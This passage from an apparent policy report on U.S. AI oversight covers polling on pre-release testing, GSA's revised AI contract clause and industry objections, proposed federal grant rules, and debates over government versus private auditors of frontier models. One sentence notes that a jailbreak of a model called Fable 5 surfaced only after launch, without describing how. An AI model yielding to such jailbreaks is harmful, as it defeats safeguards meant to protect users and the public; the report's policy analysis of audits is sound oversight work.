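AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight questions from this poll, on which support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest on a question about national security testing that mentioned the objection that testing could slow American AI development. It was highest when respondents chose between mandatory safety measures and no regulation of AI, which made the mandatory option look moderate. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in web panels, and its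 4.2-point margin of error does not account for differences between people who join such panels and other voters.

In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments for and against several proposals, to test whether support would hold after people heard both sides. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, but 79% still favoured making AI programs pass a government test before use. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that this question was about programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care. The result therefore applies only loosely to frontier models.

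Americans seem to prefer independent auditors to government ones. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 72% of respondents to a 2025 Gallup survey said independent experts should test AI systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves. The figures total more than 100%, so many respondents evidently wanted more than one kind of tester.

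The question closest to certification comes from an AI Policy Institute poll in early 2025. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% supported mandatory safety measures together with pre-deployment approval by a government board, which would certify that a company had properly accounted for extreme risks.

These questions are all about testing or audits in general, not about whether the government should make an audit a condition of funding. Support for a funding condition could be lower, because some people who want every company to face review might find it too weak, or higher, because some people who dislike regulation might accept a condition that companies can avoid by refusing the money.

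### The General Services Administration's AI clause

Companies have recently had to respond to AI terms in federal contracts rather than grants. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, circulated drafts of a contract clause on language models in early 2026 and formally asked for comments in June. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected the clause to apply across GSA's governmentwide contracts.

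The clause mainly protects government data that agencies put into language models, and it does not require an audit before a model's release. However, the June draft required contractors to pass some of their duties on to the companies that develop, run or integrate the models. Bullock and colleagues proposed a similar requirement to extend safety terms to companies that take no federal money.

GSA received more than 75 comments. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were particularly worried about open-source models and models made by someone else. Nvidia pointed out that the publisher of an open model may have no relationship with the government and never receive its data. Such a publisher could not meet the flow-down terms, so contractors could not use its model. Palantir,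 which gives customers access to other companies' models through its platform, objected to being held responsible for models it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no authority to make a government-wide rule.

BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) argued that contractors cannot pass requirements up ("flow up") to the developers whose models they use. BSA, which represents software companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, also objected to limits on foreign-controlled components, because fine-tuning and distillation can hide which older models a new one came from. GSA had not said how much influence an older model must have before the new one counts as derived from it.

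NSF would have the same problem if the universities in the hypothetical award started from another developer's open-weight model. They could give the auditor their own training data but perhaps not the original developer's. NSF would have to specify in the award whether they could still get a certificate. Otherwise, the auditor could refuse to issue one because of records the universities never had.

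Contractors also warned that they might sell elsewhere. At a July hearing, a Palantir lawyer said that agencies might have to buy AI outside GSA's contracts if the clause stayed as written (FedScoop, 2026). Companies have a reason to exaggerate such warnings while the terms can still change. But an audit condition in only one agency's contracts would be weak if companies could avoid it by selling through other agencies' contracts.

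#### What GSA changed

GSA issued a revised clause in late September and made it mandatory from October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes several concessions. Contractors now have to pass the duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data, much as Nvidia had asked. The clause also no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally, unless a contracting officer decides otherwise.

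Contractors do not have to pass on the foreign-control terms for fully open models. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that a model qualifies only if its architecture, weights, code and training data are all public. Olmo 3 would probably qualify, but a model with only public weights would not. An audit condition could use the same distinction to reduce paperwork, since an auditor can inspect public training data without negotiating for access. The distinction would not justify a weaker test, because a fully open model is as easy to misuse as an open-weight one.

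The government also gained the power to run automated tests of a model for safety, bias and other factors, and to stop using the model at any time. The June draft had allowed it to suspend use only until the contractor fixed a problem. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards.

Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that reactions were mostly favourable but cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement on earlier drafts. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the government could still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase people could interpret very differently. The Alliance for Digital Innovation said that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the federal market.

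### Universities and the proposed grant rules

Research institutions have worried more about losing grants unpredictably than about any single grant condition. On July 13, 2026, leading universities and research groups asked the administration to withdraw OMB's proposed rewrite of the Uniform Guidance. Critics said it would politicise how agencies award and end grants (Singh, 2026, *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants*). Experts were still warning in December that it would undercut peer review, McLean reported.

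The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) made the most detailed case about costs. In its comment to OMB, FAS applied NIH's estimate of the cost per publication to NSF's awards. It calculated that the rewrite's limits on charging publication costs to grants would affect $125 million to $185 million a year at NSF alone. Federal rules require a full cost-benefit analysis when a regulation's annual economic effect reaches $100 million, and FAS said OMB should have done one. Much of this money is an existing cost that would move from grants to universities.

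Direct spending on AI audits could be much smaller. NSF makes roughly 8,300 awards a year. If 20 of them each produced a model that needed a $1 million audit, the audits would cost $20 million a year.

The effect of uncertainty about funding is harder to estimate. FAS noted that a competitive application takes months of work, and that a university that wins an award may hire staff, enrol graduate students and commit its own money. If an agency can end the award for reasons unrelated to the recipient's performance, some researchers may decide applying is not worth the risk. FAS also found contradictions in NSF's draft guidance, which disallowed publication costs in one place and permitted them in another.

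FAS proposed minimum protections in case OMB kept review by political appointees. Agencies would publish their criteria before the application deadline, decide within 30 days, and explain any refusal in writing. If the appointee missed the deadline, the award would proceed unless the agency head had extended the time for good cause. An audit condition could adopt most of these protections, but not automatic approval for open-weight models.

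The federation that objected to the grant rewrite has also proposed a federal clearing house for AI evaluations, so opposition to the rewrite should not count as opposition to AI audits. The federation's objections suggest that universities would accept an audit more readily if they knew its terms before applying and could rely on them for the whole award.

### Who should face an audit, and who should perform it

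Some of the strongest supporters of testing want a law instead of a funding condition. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), from the think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting of frontier models before release, whoever funds them. Sexton's main reason is that companies can walk away from a voluntary system at any time. They can do the same with a grant. Sexton also argues that decisions based on a developer's relationship with the White House look political, even if they are not, and that a public process would be more predictable.

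Third Way considers having either CAISI or licensed private auditors do the audits. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but its $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing, and direct government control could let a president block models for political reasons. Private auditors might work faster, but the companies they audit would pay them, and they could become "rubber stamps". Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, whichever option it chooses.

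Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and a draft called the Great American AI Act, include such auditors. Sexton points out that neither would require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict the model.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also argues that compliance must be mandatory and that government must have the final say over safety standards. By that test, vetting as a condition of federal contracts could supplement a law but not replace it, since a company can decline the contract. ARI does not think a market of independent private auditors exists yet, so it wants the government to provide the first audits. Private auditors could take over gradually,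 with government approval.

Dean Ball, who contributed to the Trump administration's AI strategy and was about to join OpenAI, favours private auditors from the start. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written after the government intervened in the releases of June 2026, he argues that agencies would struggle to pay enough for technical experts or to change their methods quickly. Under his proposal, the government would license auditors to examine whole companies instead of individual models. At first, they would mostly check whether a company followed its own safety plan. ARI rejects standards set by developers alone, because companies could benefit from weak ones. Ball acknowledges this weakness, but thinks the leading companies are currently best placed to write the standards and that auditors would help improve them.

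#### The cost of waiting

Ball objects on economic grounds to restrictions on release, especially when nobody knows what a company must do to satisfy the government. A developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay cuts into the model's most profitable period. Companies are also building data centers on the assumption that they can sell AI worldwide. He warns that if the government limited new models to a small group of customers, investors could lose confidence, which would affect energy and manufacturing as well as AI.

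An audit with a fixed deadline would be much less disruptive than an open-ended restriction. Ball's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that developers need experience with large numbers of users to improve their safeguards, and no test before release can fully provide it. Officials learned about the Fable 5 jailbreak only after the model's launch, which supports his argument. This is a good argument for a short audit followed by close monitoring when the model is hosted, but it is much weaker for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot repair after release.

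Ball does see a possible role for federal purchasing. The government could buy models only from certified companies, and he expects that large businesses would avoid uncertified developers and that insurers might refuse to cover them. If he is right, a contract condition could put more pressure on a company than the value of its federal sales suggests. OpenAI included third-party audits and a "procurement gate" in its blueprint for federal rules. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that these measures depend on other steps that OpenAI did not state.

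#### The case for open academic research

A university researcher who publishes open models could object that audits would favour the largest companies. An audit fee that was a large expense for a developer like Ai2 would be minor for a leading company, which also has lawyers and safety staff who can deal with the auditor. A university might decide to publish only small models, leaving other scientists more dependent on commercial systems they cannot fully examine.

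More than 230 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, defended open-weight models in a July 2026 letter. They wrote that these models let people inspect and modify AI and avoid depending on a single supplier, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. These are good reasons to protect open research, but models that could give someone dangerous new help still need testing.

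Even a narrow rule could discourage harmless work if researchers are unsure whether it applies to them. FAS cites the Wolf Amendment, which restricts NASA's cooperation with China, as a case where the burden of seeking an exception discouraged useful collaborations. NSF could reduce this risk by telling applicants in advance which models are exempt. Sexton also wants vetting rules that do not deter responsible competition.
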